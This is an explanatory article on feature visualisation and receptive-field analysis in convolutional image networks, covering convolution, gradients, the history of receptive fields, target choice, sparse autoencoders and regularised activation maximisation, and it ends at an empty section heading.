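# Feature visualisation and receptive-field analysis in convolutional neural networks

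## What a unit in a convolutional network responds to, and where it looks

Feature visualisation and receptive-field analysis are two methods for studying the inside of a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns from examples to recognise things in images. The network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a large set of numbers from the numbers in the layer before. The last layer gives the result, for example one score for "dog" and another for "bus". The numbers in between have no labels, because the network learns to compute them during training and no programmer decides what they stand for. Feature visualisation makes or finds images that strongly raise one of these numbers, to show what pattern it depends on. Receptive-field analysis establishes which region of the image can affect that number, and how strongly each pixel in the region does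 so.

### Convolution on a row of eight pixels

Convolution is easiest to follow in one dimension, for example with a row of eight grey pixels whose brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and a filter (or kernel) with the weights −1, 0, +1. Convolution lays the filter over the first three pixels, multiplies each brightness value by the weight above it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation, until the filter reaches the end of the row.

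| Pixels under the filter | Their values | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 1, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 to 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 5, 5, 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 5, 2, 2 | −3 | 0 |

The sum is positive where the row goes from dark to bright, negative where it goes from bright to dark, and zero where the brightness stays the same, so this filter detects edges. The last column applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. (Strictly, convolution flips the filter before multiplying, and these networks do not. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls the name something of a misnomer for that reason.)

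Each of the six numbers in the last column is the activation of one unit at one position. The six units share this filter and together make up a channel. In a real network, the filter is a small block of weights, for instance three pixels high, three wide and three deep to cover red, green and blue. It moves across and down the image, so a channel is a grid of units. Each layer applies many filters. The first layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, has 96. Filters in later layers take their input from the channels of the layer below. Training sets all the weights, along with a constant (the bias) that the layer adds to each sum.

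Some authors use "feature map" for the grid of activations of one channel, and others use it for the output of a whole layer with all its channels stacked. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* also uses "unit" for entire channels and layers. Its notation is still useful. It writes h(n, x, y, z) for the activation at horizontal position x and vertical position y of channel z in layer n, so a unit has all four indices and a channel has only n and z.

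Three more terms describe how layers handle position. Stride is the step by which the filter moves. A stride of 2 in the example would give only the sums 0, 4 and −3. Padding adds extra pixels, usually zeros, around the border so that the output does not shrink. With one zero at each end, the row yields eight sums instead of six, but the first (1) and last (−2) come from edges that the picture does not contain. Pooling merges neighbouring units of a channel. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each group, so pooling 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 in pairs gives 4, 4, 0. The second of those three numbers stays at 4 if the picture shifts one pixel to the right. Pooling therefore makes the output somewhat less sensitive to movement, but also slightly less precise about where an edge lies.

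### The gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels

Both methods use the gradient of an activation with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel alone gets brighter. The activation of the second unit in the table is the value of pixel 4 minus the value of pixel 2, so its gradient is +1 at pixel 4, −1 at pixel 2, and 0 everywhere else. Brightening pixel 4 from 5 to 5.1 raises the activation from 4 to 4.1.

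In the first layer, the gradient of an active unit with respect to the input is the unit's filter. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) notes that, among input patterns of a fixed overall magnitude, the one that activates a first-layer unit most is also proportional to its filter. Displaying the unit's weights as a small picture therefore shows what it responds to.

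Deeper layers do not allow this, because ReLU and pooling intervene. Let the matrix W hold the weights of the first layer, and let v hold the weights with which one second-layer unit combines the first-layer activations. Before its own ReLU, that unit has the gradient

vᵀ D W

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer unit that is above zero on the present image and a 0 for every one that is not. Erhan and colleagues derive the same expression for networks with a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU, in which case the diagonal holds the slopes of that function. More layers add more factors of this kind. Software multiplies them out from the chosen unit back to the pixels in a single pass. Training relies on the same backward pass, except that there it serves to adjust the weights, and here the weights stay fixed.

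Because D depends on the image, a gradient applies only to that image and to small changes in it. The fifth unit in the table has a weighted sum of −3, so its activation after ReLU is 0 and its gradient is 0 at every pixel. Yet if pixel 7 goes from 2 to 6, the activation rises to 1. A pixel with a gradient of zero can therefore still influence the unit. Max pooling has a similar effect, because the gradient passes only through the largest unit in each group.

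Feature visualisation uses the gradient as the direction in which to change an image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image along the gradient until it activates the target. Receptive-field analysis instead uses the size of the gradient at each pixel to measure that pixel's influence.

### Which pattern, and which region

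An analyst can ask which pattern raises a unit's activation and which region of the input can affect it. For the edge filter above, the same three weights determine both, but this is true only in the first layer.

A unit U in a second layer could take the largest of the six activations in the table. On the row of eight pixels, U would have the value 4. Its region would be the whole row, since every pixel feeds at least one of the six activations. Its pattern would be a dark pixel with a bright one two places to the right, at any position in the row.

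An analyst who knows only a unit's region can't distinguish U from a unit that computes the average brightness of the row, because both regions cover the same eight pixels. This is true even though a row of eight 5s gives the averaging unit an activation of 5 and U an activation of 0.

Suppose the analyst has only the pattern produced by repeatedly adjusting a noisy row of pixels to raise U. The gradient passes only through the winning position, so the pattern contains one step from dark to bright, say at pixels 3 to 5, and leftover noise elsewhere. The third unit in the table, whose region is just those three pixels, would produce the same step. To tell which of the two units produced the pattern, the analyst has to move the step. Moving it to pixels 6 to 8, on an otherwise even background, leaves U as high as before but reduces the third unit's output to zero.

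The region a unit responds to can also be defined in several ways, depending on what counts as affecting the unit. The theoretical receptive field is the whole region connected to the unit by any path through the network, so it depends only on the architecture. The effective receptive field is the part of that region with a non-negligible influence on the unit, as measured by gradients. The empirical receptive field is the region found to matter when parts of real images are covered and the change in activation is recorded. Attribution is narrower, because it takes one image and assigns each part a share of the activation that image produced.

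### Receptive fields before neural networks

Physiologists faced both questions long before convolutional networks existed. Fu traces the term "receptive field" to Charles Sherrington, who introduced it in 1906 to describe the area of skin that triggers the scratch reflex. H. Keffer Hartline brought it to vision in the 1930s by isolating single fibres of a frog's optic nerve and shining light on different parts of the retina. In his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), Hartline put the field of one such fibre at about a square millimetre of retina. He also found that the fields overlap extensively, so that one small patch of retina belongs to the fields of many fibres. Some of these fibres fired for as long as the light was on, some only when it changed, and some only when it dimmed. Fibres with fields in nearly the same place could thus have quite different preferred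 stimuli. According to Fu, Hartline also observed that the edges of a field moved with the intensity of the light and with how far the retina had adapted to it.

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues looked for the stimulus that causes the largest activity in a single fibre, a manual form of feature visualisation. They wrote that it had been common knowledge for twenty years that each fibre draws on a fair-sized area of the retina. They found that the fibre is excited mostly by local variation of the light within this area, rather than by the light's intensity.

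The closest biological counterpart to the unit U is a cell in the cat's visual cortex. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of retina or visual field over which one can influence its firing. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex and classed 233 as "simple" and 70 as "complex". A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory areas, side by side, and a map of these areas made with small spots of light usually predicts how the cell will respond to a bar or an edge. It resembles a first-layer filter, whose weights show both place and pattern. For complex cells, such a map either failed to predict the response or could not be drawn, so Hubel and Wiesel could outline the field but still had to search for the stimulus. One complex cell gave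 no response to round spots of any size. After much trial and error with other shapes, they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit of light, almost regardless of where the slit lay within a field three degrees across.

### From the visual cortex to present methods

The resemblance is partly a matter of descent. As Fu recounts, Kunihiko Fukushima modelled his Neocognitron of 1980 on Hubel and Wiesel's results, with layers of "S-cells" that detect local features and layers of "C-cells" that pool their responses. These became the convolutional and pooling layers of later networks. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories applied one shared filter across the whole image, trained the weights by backpropagation, and used the result to read handwritten zip codes. Four later networks recur in work on visualisation and receptive fields, usually in versions trained on ImageNet,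 a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, mostly of objects:

- AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition challenge of 2012 by a wide margin, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit draws on all units of the layer before.
- VGG, from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford (2014), uses small filters throughout and comes in versions of 11, 16 and 19 layers.
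- GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. Molnar counts over 5,000 channels in it.
- ResNet (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers unchanged, which made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers.

Activation maximisation, the form of feature visualisation that optimises an image, is older than all four. Erhan and colleagues named it in 2009. Researchers could already find the real images that most activate a unit, but they had to decide how many to keep and guess what those images had in common. Erhan and colleagues instead searched among all inputs of a given size. They used deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two earlier kinds of layered network without convolution, trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They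 were surprised that, from nine random starting points, most searches for a given unit ended in roughly the same pattern. This result has not carried over cleanly to large networks trained on photographs. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

A dedicated account of receptive-field computation in convolutional networks came later, in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents this computation as a "complementary perspective" to work that includes feature visualisation. It examines how much input signals may affect an output feature and maps that feature back to the input region that produced it. A network whose receptive field is too small may fail to recognise large objects. Earlier derivations covered networks with a single path from input to output, such as AlexNet and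 VGG. Inception networks and ResNet have many paths, whose regions can differ in size and need not share a centre, and people often did the calculations by hand. Araujo and colleagues extended the derivation to these networks and released a software library that carries it out.

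## Choosing a target and collecting the real images that activate it

Before making or searching for an image, an analyst has to decide which of the network's values it should increase. *Feature Visualization* lists five options, given here in Molnar's notation.

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One unit | h(n, x, y, z) |
| One channel | sum of h(n, x, y, z) over all positions x, y |
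| A whole layer (the DeepDream objective) | sum of h(n, x, y, z)² over all positions and channels |
| Score of class k, before the softmax | s(k) |
| Probability of class k, after the softmax | p(k) = exp(s(k)) / sum of exp(s(j)) over all classes j |

The softmax, the formula in the last row, turns the final layer's scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A single unit is the right target when position matters. It responds to one fixed region of the image, so an analyst can compare the resulting picture with that region. A unit near the border also receives padding and may behave differently from units in the middle. The channel objective suits the more common question of what a filter detects, and Olah and colleagues used it for most of their images. It sums the filter's activations over every position, so an optimised image tends to show the pattern many times.

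The layer objective takes its name from DeepDream, a Google program from 2015 that turned photographs into dreamlike scenes. Squaring each activation h gives the most active units the most influence, since the gradient of h² is 2h times the gradient of h. A search that starts from a photograph therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in it. The result gives a first impression of the layer but doesn't show which channel contributed what.

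For a whole class, the target can be either the score or the probability. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 2 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for bus. The probability of dog is then 0.47. If the image changes so that the cat score falls to −2 while the dog score stays at 2, the probability of dog rises to 0.87, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog. Maximising the dog score does not reward lowering the cat score, and Olah and colleagues report that it usually gives better-looking images.

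Another possible reason Olah and colleagues give is that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The gradient of p(k) with respect to s(k) is p(k)(1 − p(k)), which is only about 0.001 if 1,000 classes start with equal probability. Working with logarithms makes the problem more tractable, but they found the results no better than with raw probabilities, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The probability is still the right target for studying what makes the network prefer one class to another. It also becomes usable when a strong image prior keeps the image natural.

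### Directions, concept vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

At each position, a layer outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. An analyst can weight these numbers with any vector v and maximise

Σ v(z) h(n, x, y, z), summed over the channels z,

at one position or over all of them. The vector v is a direction in activation space, a space with one axis per channel. If v has a 1 for one channel and a 0 for every other, the target is that channel again. When Olah and colleagues added a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic.

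A concept vector is a direction derived from labelled images. For example, the analyst collects images with and without horses, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the classifier's weights as v. The classifier may separate them using something other than the horses. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained such classifiers on ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then gathered images without the object that the classifier had misclassified as containing it, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other images without the object.

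The second classifier's training images did not show the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room. Much of a concept vector's response may therefore come from the object's usual surroundings. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, so the vector is worth visualising even though it already has a name.

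A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of feature activations, most of which are usually zero for any given input. Each feature i has an activation f(i) and a direction d(i), and the rebuilt activations are b + Σ f(i) d(i), where b is a constant vector.

The target for a visualisation is then f(i). This requires no labelled images, but the features have no names. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 network that he had adapted to Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. When he optimised an image to maximise a feature that was most active on images of golf balls, it changed from noise to circular shapes and then to objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. The autoencoder took its input from the last pooling layer, which averages over all positions, so its features have no position.

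### Whether channels or other directions are easier to interpret

Early studies disagreed about whether single channels are more meaningful than random directions. Olah and colleagues recount that Szegedy and colleagues found the two equally meaningful, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that single channels were meaningful more often. Olah and colleagues could often interpret random directions themselves, but less often than single channels. These results leave open whether a deliberate search could find directions more meaningful than either.

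The main reason to expect this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more patterns than it has channels by giving each pattern its own combination of channels. A layer with n channels can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. If networks use these extra directions, some channels will respond to several unrelated things, as the GoogLeNet channel for cats, foxes and cars does.

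*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) looked for such directions by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. Earlier researchers had found a family of channels that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but no channel covered some orientations. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others covered several of the missing orientations.

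One channel in the same network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on active features. As the penalty grew, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the features an analyst finds depend partly on a setting they chose. Gorton presents this as a very early report, with examples rather than a systematic comparison.

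The side-by-side filters of InceptionV1, known as branches, pose a further problem because many features draw on several branches at once, so an autoencoder trained on only one will miss part of them. Gorton found this after first training on a single branch in the later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines the branches further and gives examples of superposition across layers, but leaves an automated survey of the whole network to future work.

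Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested with 481 people whether learned directions in ResNet50 and VGG16 are easier to interpret than single channels. They obtained the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, an older way of splitting activations into additive parts, because they consider it more stable than sparse autoencoders. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a target and nine contrasting ones, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Participants found the learned directions easier than single channels in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but the difference appeared only with the learned directions.

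Participants can often do this task by ruling out the wrong answer, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* using an earlier version of it. When they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the target, participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50, against 50% for guessing. The 2024 experiments controlled for clues from the images' subject matter, so their result probably holds, but raw accuracies in such a test overstate how interpretable the targets are.

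More work on sparse autoencoders now concerns vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, without sliding filters over the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind test of 640 visualisations per layer, some of single neurons and some of autoencoder features. Raters judged each one as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field rated the autoencoder features as more interpretable than the neurons at every layer.

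However, feeling that you understand a feature is weak evidence that you do. Colin and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe autoencoder features from six vision transformers and click where each feature would appear in a new image. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, but its features ranked last for how well people located them and how closely their descriptions agreed. On the location test, where 50 is chance, DINOv2 scored 71 and a transformer of the same size trained on labelled images scored 86. The study shows that autoencoder features are much clearer in some networks than in others, but it can't show whether they are clearer than single neurons, which it did not test.

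*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoder features with attributes that people had marked in images. Klotz and colleagues describe how one concept can split across several features, so that "striped belly" might become one feature for the stripes and another for the belly. They also made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matching features changed as expected. Autoencoders with more features matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the pairs, so they recommend a moderate number of features.

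Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the usual measures of how interpretable such features are. Most did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a written description of it. Chiaburu and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive.

A single channel is still a sensible first target in a convolutional network because it requires no extra training or choice of settings. Learned directions did better in direct tests with people and are worth the effort when the real images that activate a channel fall into unrelated groups. Some of these directions are likely to capture only part of a concept.

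### Collecting dataset examples

Dataset examples need no optimisation, and the procedure is the same for a channel, a direction or an autoencoder feature:

1. Run a large set of images through the network, preferably from the same source as its training data.
2. For each image, record the target's highest activation and the position where it occurs.
3. Rank the images by that activation.
4. Look at images from the top, the middle and the low end of the ranking.

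Storage is rarely an obstacle. For 50,000 images and 5,000 channels, each channel's highest activation in each image takes up about a gigabyte in total, and the positions of those activations take up about half as much.

Some researchers, including Chiaburu and colleagues, rank images by their average activation over all positions instead. Suppose that, on a 14 by 14 grid, one image produces an activation of 10 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while a second produces 1 everywhere. The first ranks higher by the maximum (10 to 1), but the second ranks higher by the average (1 to about 0.05). The maximum favours small, distinct patterns, while the average favours textures that fill the picture. The average corresponds to the channel objective and the maximum to the objective for a single unit, so an analyst who compares real images with an optimised one should use a ranking method and an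 objective that correspond.

The recorded position matters most in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that early-layer features often fire on only a few patches, sometimes just one, which makes the whole image uninformative. In a transformer that divides the image into 196 patches, one patch covers about half a percent of the picture, and a viewer cannot tell which one activated the feature. The study found that early features that had looked uninterpretable made sense when the most strongly activating patches themselves were shown. Early units in convolutional networks also depend on small regions, so showing a crop around the recorded position that covers the measured region solves the same problem.

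Looking only at the images that activate the target most strongly can mislead, because they may all share a pattern that the other images lack. Gorton therefore divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a similar recommendation to show images from various quantiles, which are groups with equal numbers of images. When most images activate the target only weakly, most quantiles contain weak responses, so equal intervals show more of the rare strong ones.

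*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* draws nine images at random from the 150 that activate the target most strongly, which is less likely to produce near-identical photographs than taking the top nine. Among the images with the weakest activations, many tie at zero after ReLU and can be ranked only by their sums before ReLU.

Real images show more variety than a single optimised image. For one GoogLeNet channel, Olah and colleagues obtained an optimised image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The real images suggested that the channel responds to fur texture more generally, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

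But real images also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds often include a bird feeder, and those of koalas often include eucalyptus. If all the top images for a channel show hummingbirds at feeders, the channel may respond to the bird, the feeder or both. Images from the middle of the ranking sometimes help, if they include a feeder without a bird.

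A ranking can also only include images that are in the dataset. Flovik found a feature in his ResNet-18 whose top images showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, and he named it the "Tower Feature". It might respond just as strongly to lighthouses, but Imagenette has no lighthouse class.

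## Optimising an image to activate the target

Activation maximisation is not limited to the images in a dataset, because it treats the pixels as adjustable numbers and changes them until the target's activation is high. The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read the target's activation a(x), where x stands for all the pixel values.
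3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation no longer rises or after a fixed number of rounds.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is the step size.

Erhan and colleagues started with each pixel set to a random value between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset. One step size worked for all the units in a layer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet and started from an image of zeros. They had trained their network on images with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average. They added the average back to display the result.

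### A linear unit, where the answer is exact

A unit with weights w = (3, −4) that takes two pixels x as input computes w·x = |w||x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x, and |w| = 5. If x must have length 1, the activation is 5 cos θ, which is largest when x points in the same direction as w. The best input is therefore w divided by its length, (0.6, −0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + (−4) × (−0.8) = 5.

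Gradient ascent finds the same answer. The gradient is (3, −4) everywhere. If we start at (0, 1), use a step size of 0.1 and rescale to length 1 after each step, the activation rises from −4 to −2.2, 0.3, 2.4, 3.7 and 4.4, and then approaches 5.

Without a limit on length there is no best input, because any input with a positive activation can be scaled up to give a larger one. For example, (6, −8) gives 50 and (60, −80) gives 500. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) point out the same problem in deep networks without normalisation layers, where widening the range of pixel values increases activations proportionally.

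A penalty can replace the fixed length. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score minus λ|x|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the linear unit, the gradient of this objective is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). Setting λ to 2.5 gives (0.6, −0.8) again, and setting it to 0.25 gives (6, −8).

### When the unit is not linear

For a deeper unit, the gradient depends on the current image, so the algorithm must recompute it at every step. Simonyan and colleagues describe the score near any given image as approximately linear, with the gradient as w. Each step follows this linear approximation, and a step that is too long leaves the region around the current image where the approximation is accurate.

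The ascent can also end at a local maximum. Suppose a unit takes the larger of 3x₁ − 4x₂ and 4x₂, as max pooling over two filters would. At (1, 0), the first expression is larger, and the ascent leads to (0.6, −0.8), with an activation of 5. At (0, 1), the second is larger. A step along its gradient, (0, 4), only lengthens x, and the rescaling undoes this, so the search stays at (0, 1) with an activation of 4. The unit responds to both final patterns, which is one reason to try several starting images. Erhan and colleagues kept the best of nine runs for each unit, though the final activations were close to one another.

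If ReLU sets the target's activation to zero on the starting image, the gradient is also zero and the image never changes. The analyst can avoid this by maximising the target's value before ReLU or by choosing another starting image.

The procedure does not ensure that the optimised image activates only the target. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. Erhan and colleagues tested each optimised image on the other units in the layer and found that most images mainly activated their own unit. However, their networks were small and had no similar-looking animal classes.

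### Why the plain procedure produces noise

Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies, measured in cycles across the image. Broad areas of light and shade are low-frequency, and differences from one pixel to the next are high-frequency. On a large convolutional network, plain gradient ascent produces mostly high-frequency patterns. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the class "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not help. Long runs bring out some of the pattern that the unit detects in real images, but the noise still dominates.

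Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. If the same ascent starts from a photograph of a school bus and maximises the score for "ostrich", it can change the classification while people still see a bus.

The linear case suggests how this is possible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each entry of the gradient has a magnitude of 0.01, and the ascent moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about 15. A change of 0.01 per value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is too small to notice. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) cite this locally linear behaviour as an explanation for why so many unnatural images produce extreme activations.

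It does not explain why the changes are so fine-grained. Strided convolution and pooling are probably an important part of the reason. Take a row of nine pixels and a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 that moves two pixels at a time. The gradient of the sum of its four outputs is

1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1

because every second pixel in the interior lies under two positions of the filter and the others lie under one. The outputs depend only on overall brightness, yet the gradient alternates from pixel to pixel. In two dimensions this becomes a checkerboard. The first layer of AlexNet has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so an interior pixel lies under four, six or nine filter positions, depending on where it is. Max pooling adds to the effect by passing the gradient to only one unit in each group. The ascent then adds this uneven pattern to the image at every step, always in the same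 places.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of their AlexNet-like networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it would amplify fine patterns more than coarse ones. The larger weights are inferred from the activations.

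The two causes could operate together, and Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the patterns form. Some of the patterns may not be noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, cite earlier evidence that networks use fine detail that people cannot recognise, and that this detail helps them classify new images correctly. A visualisation without any high frequencies could therefore leave out something the unit responds to, and every remedy for noise carries this risk to some degree.

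### Penalties on pixel values and on differences between neighbours

Many remedies maximise a(x) − R(x), the activation minus a penalty. The L2 penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, λ times the sum of all squared pixel values, shrinks every pixel by the same fraction at each step. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating and adds almost nothing to the computing time. But it does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 has the same penalty as a flat image of +1, so L2 does not specifically discourage high frequencies. In tests by Yosinski and colleagues, the optimisation failed when the L2 penalty was too strong.

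Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise the sixth power of each pixel's magnitude instead of the square. Doubling a pixel's magnitude then multiplies its penalty by 64, compared with 4 for L2, so ordinary pixels can vary fairly freely while extreme ones are penalised heavily. They also impose a hard limit at twice the typical magnitude, which was not enough by itself because many pixels ended up at the limit.

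Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, define it for a grey image as

R(x) = Σ ((x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²)^(β/2)

where the sum runs over all rows i and columns j. For a single row of pixels, this is the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β. The choice of β determines how the penalty treats edges:

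| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 (sharp edge) | 4 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (gradual change) | 4 | 4 |

With β = 1, the penalty for a sharp edge is no higher than for a gradual change. In a two-dimensional image, concentrating a large change around a single point then often gives the lowest penalty. This left isolated spikes in the images at the positions that strided layers and pooling sample. With β = 2, the spikes disappeared, but edges looked washed out. In their later paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1.5 also removed the spikes, again with some blurring compared with β = 1.

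The weight of a penalty is hard to choose because typical activations differ greatly between networks and layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the target's activation by the highest value it reaches on the ImageNet validation images, and by the square of the width of its theoretical receptive field. This let them use one set of penalty weights for all the networks they tried. An analyst who has already collected dataset examples knows the highest value and can scale the activation in the same way. Computing the penalty takes negligible time compared with the pass through the network. Their 300 optimisation steps took a few seconds for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones on an ordinary processor.

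They also tested whether such penalties help people, but on the related task of reconstructing a photograph from the activations it produces in one layer of AlexNet. Thirteen participants saw pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong regularisation and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Participants preferred some regularisation to none for every layer tested, and strong regularisation for very deep layers. The test measured how easy the pictures were to read, but a penalty could improve that and still misrepresent what the unit responds to.

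### Blurring the image and clearing unimportant pixels

Yosinski and colleagues apply an operation r to the image after each step, so the update becomes x ← r(x + η∇a(x)). The operation need not correspond to any penalty.

For blurring, r replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A Gaussian blur with a width (standard deviation) of one pixel keeps about 95% of the strength of a wave 20 pixels long, but less than 1% of one that alternates every pixel. Yosinski and colleagues blurred only every fourth step because blurring takes longer than their other operations. Repeated blurs accumulate (four of width 1 equal one of width 2), so blurring less often does not limit the total effect. Olah and colleagues note that blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, so it weakens real edges too. A bilateral filter, which gives more weight to neighbours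 of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

Even with these measures, every part of the image tends to develop some pattern, because nearly every pixel can raise the activation a little. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also tried setting pixels to zero if they had small values or contributed little to the activation. Measuring the contributions exactly would have required a separate pass through the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so they estimated them from a single backward pass by multiplying each pixel's values by its gradient.

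They tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four that gave recognisable images in different styles. The best single combination shrank the pixel values by 0.01% per step, blurred the image with a width of 1 every fourth step, and did not clear any pixels. But if a unit responds to a pattern that people don't recognise, selecting for recognisable images will make the settings that show the pattern accurately look like failures.

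### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced random jitter, which shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. The optimisation then maximises the average activation a(T(x)) over random transformations T. Each step draws one transformation, applies it to the image, and computes the gradient through it.

The gradient of the strided filter above shows why jitter reduces noise. In the interior of the row it alternates 2, 1, 2, 1. If the image moves by one pixel, the same pixels receive 1, 2, 1, 2, and the average over both positions is a uniform 1.5. Any pattern that the channel detects in both positions remains. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise attribute the benefit to jitter counteracting the loss of resolution in early layers. They shift the image by up to about a quarter of the distance between the input regions of neighbouring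 units, or about 4 pixels for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, where this distance is 16 pixels. In their images for AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

Random scaling and rotation work on the same principle. They require interpolation between pixels but add little computing time. Their main drawback is that they remove patterns that depend on exact size or orientation. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, so narrow stripes near the edge of the image tend to average out even if the unit responds to them.

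Jitter can also enlarge a single unit's pattern. The unit's region stays fixed while the image moves beneath it, so the pattern can spread beyond the region by as much as the largest shift. It is better to reduce or switch off jitter before comparing the picture with a receptive field.

### Optimising in a Fourier basis with decorrelated colours

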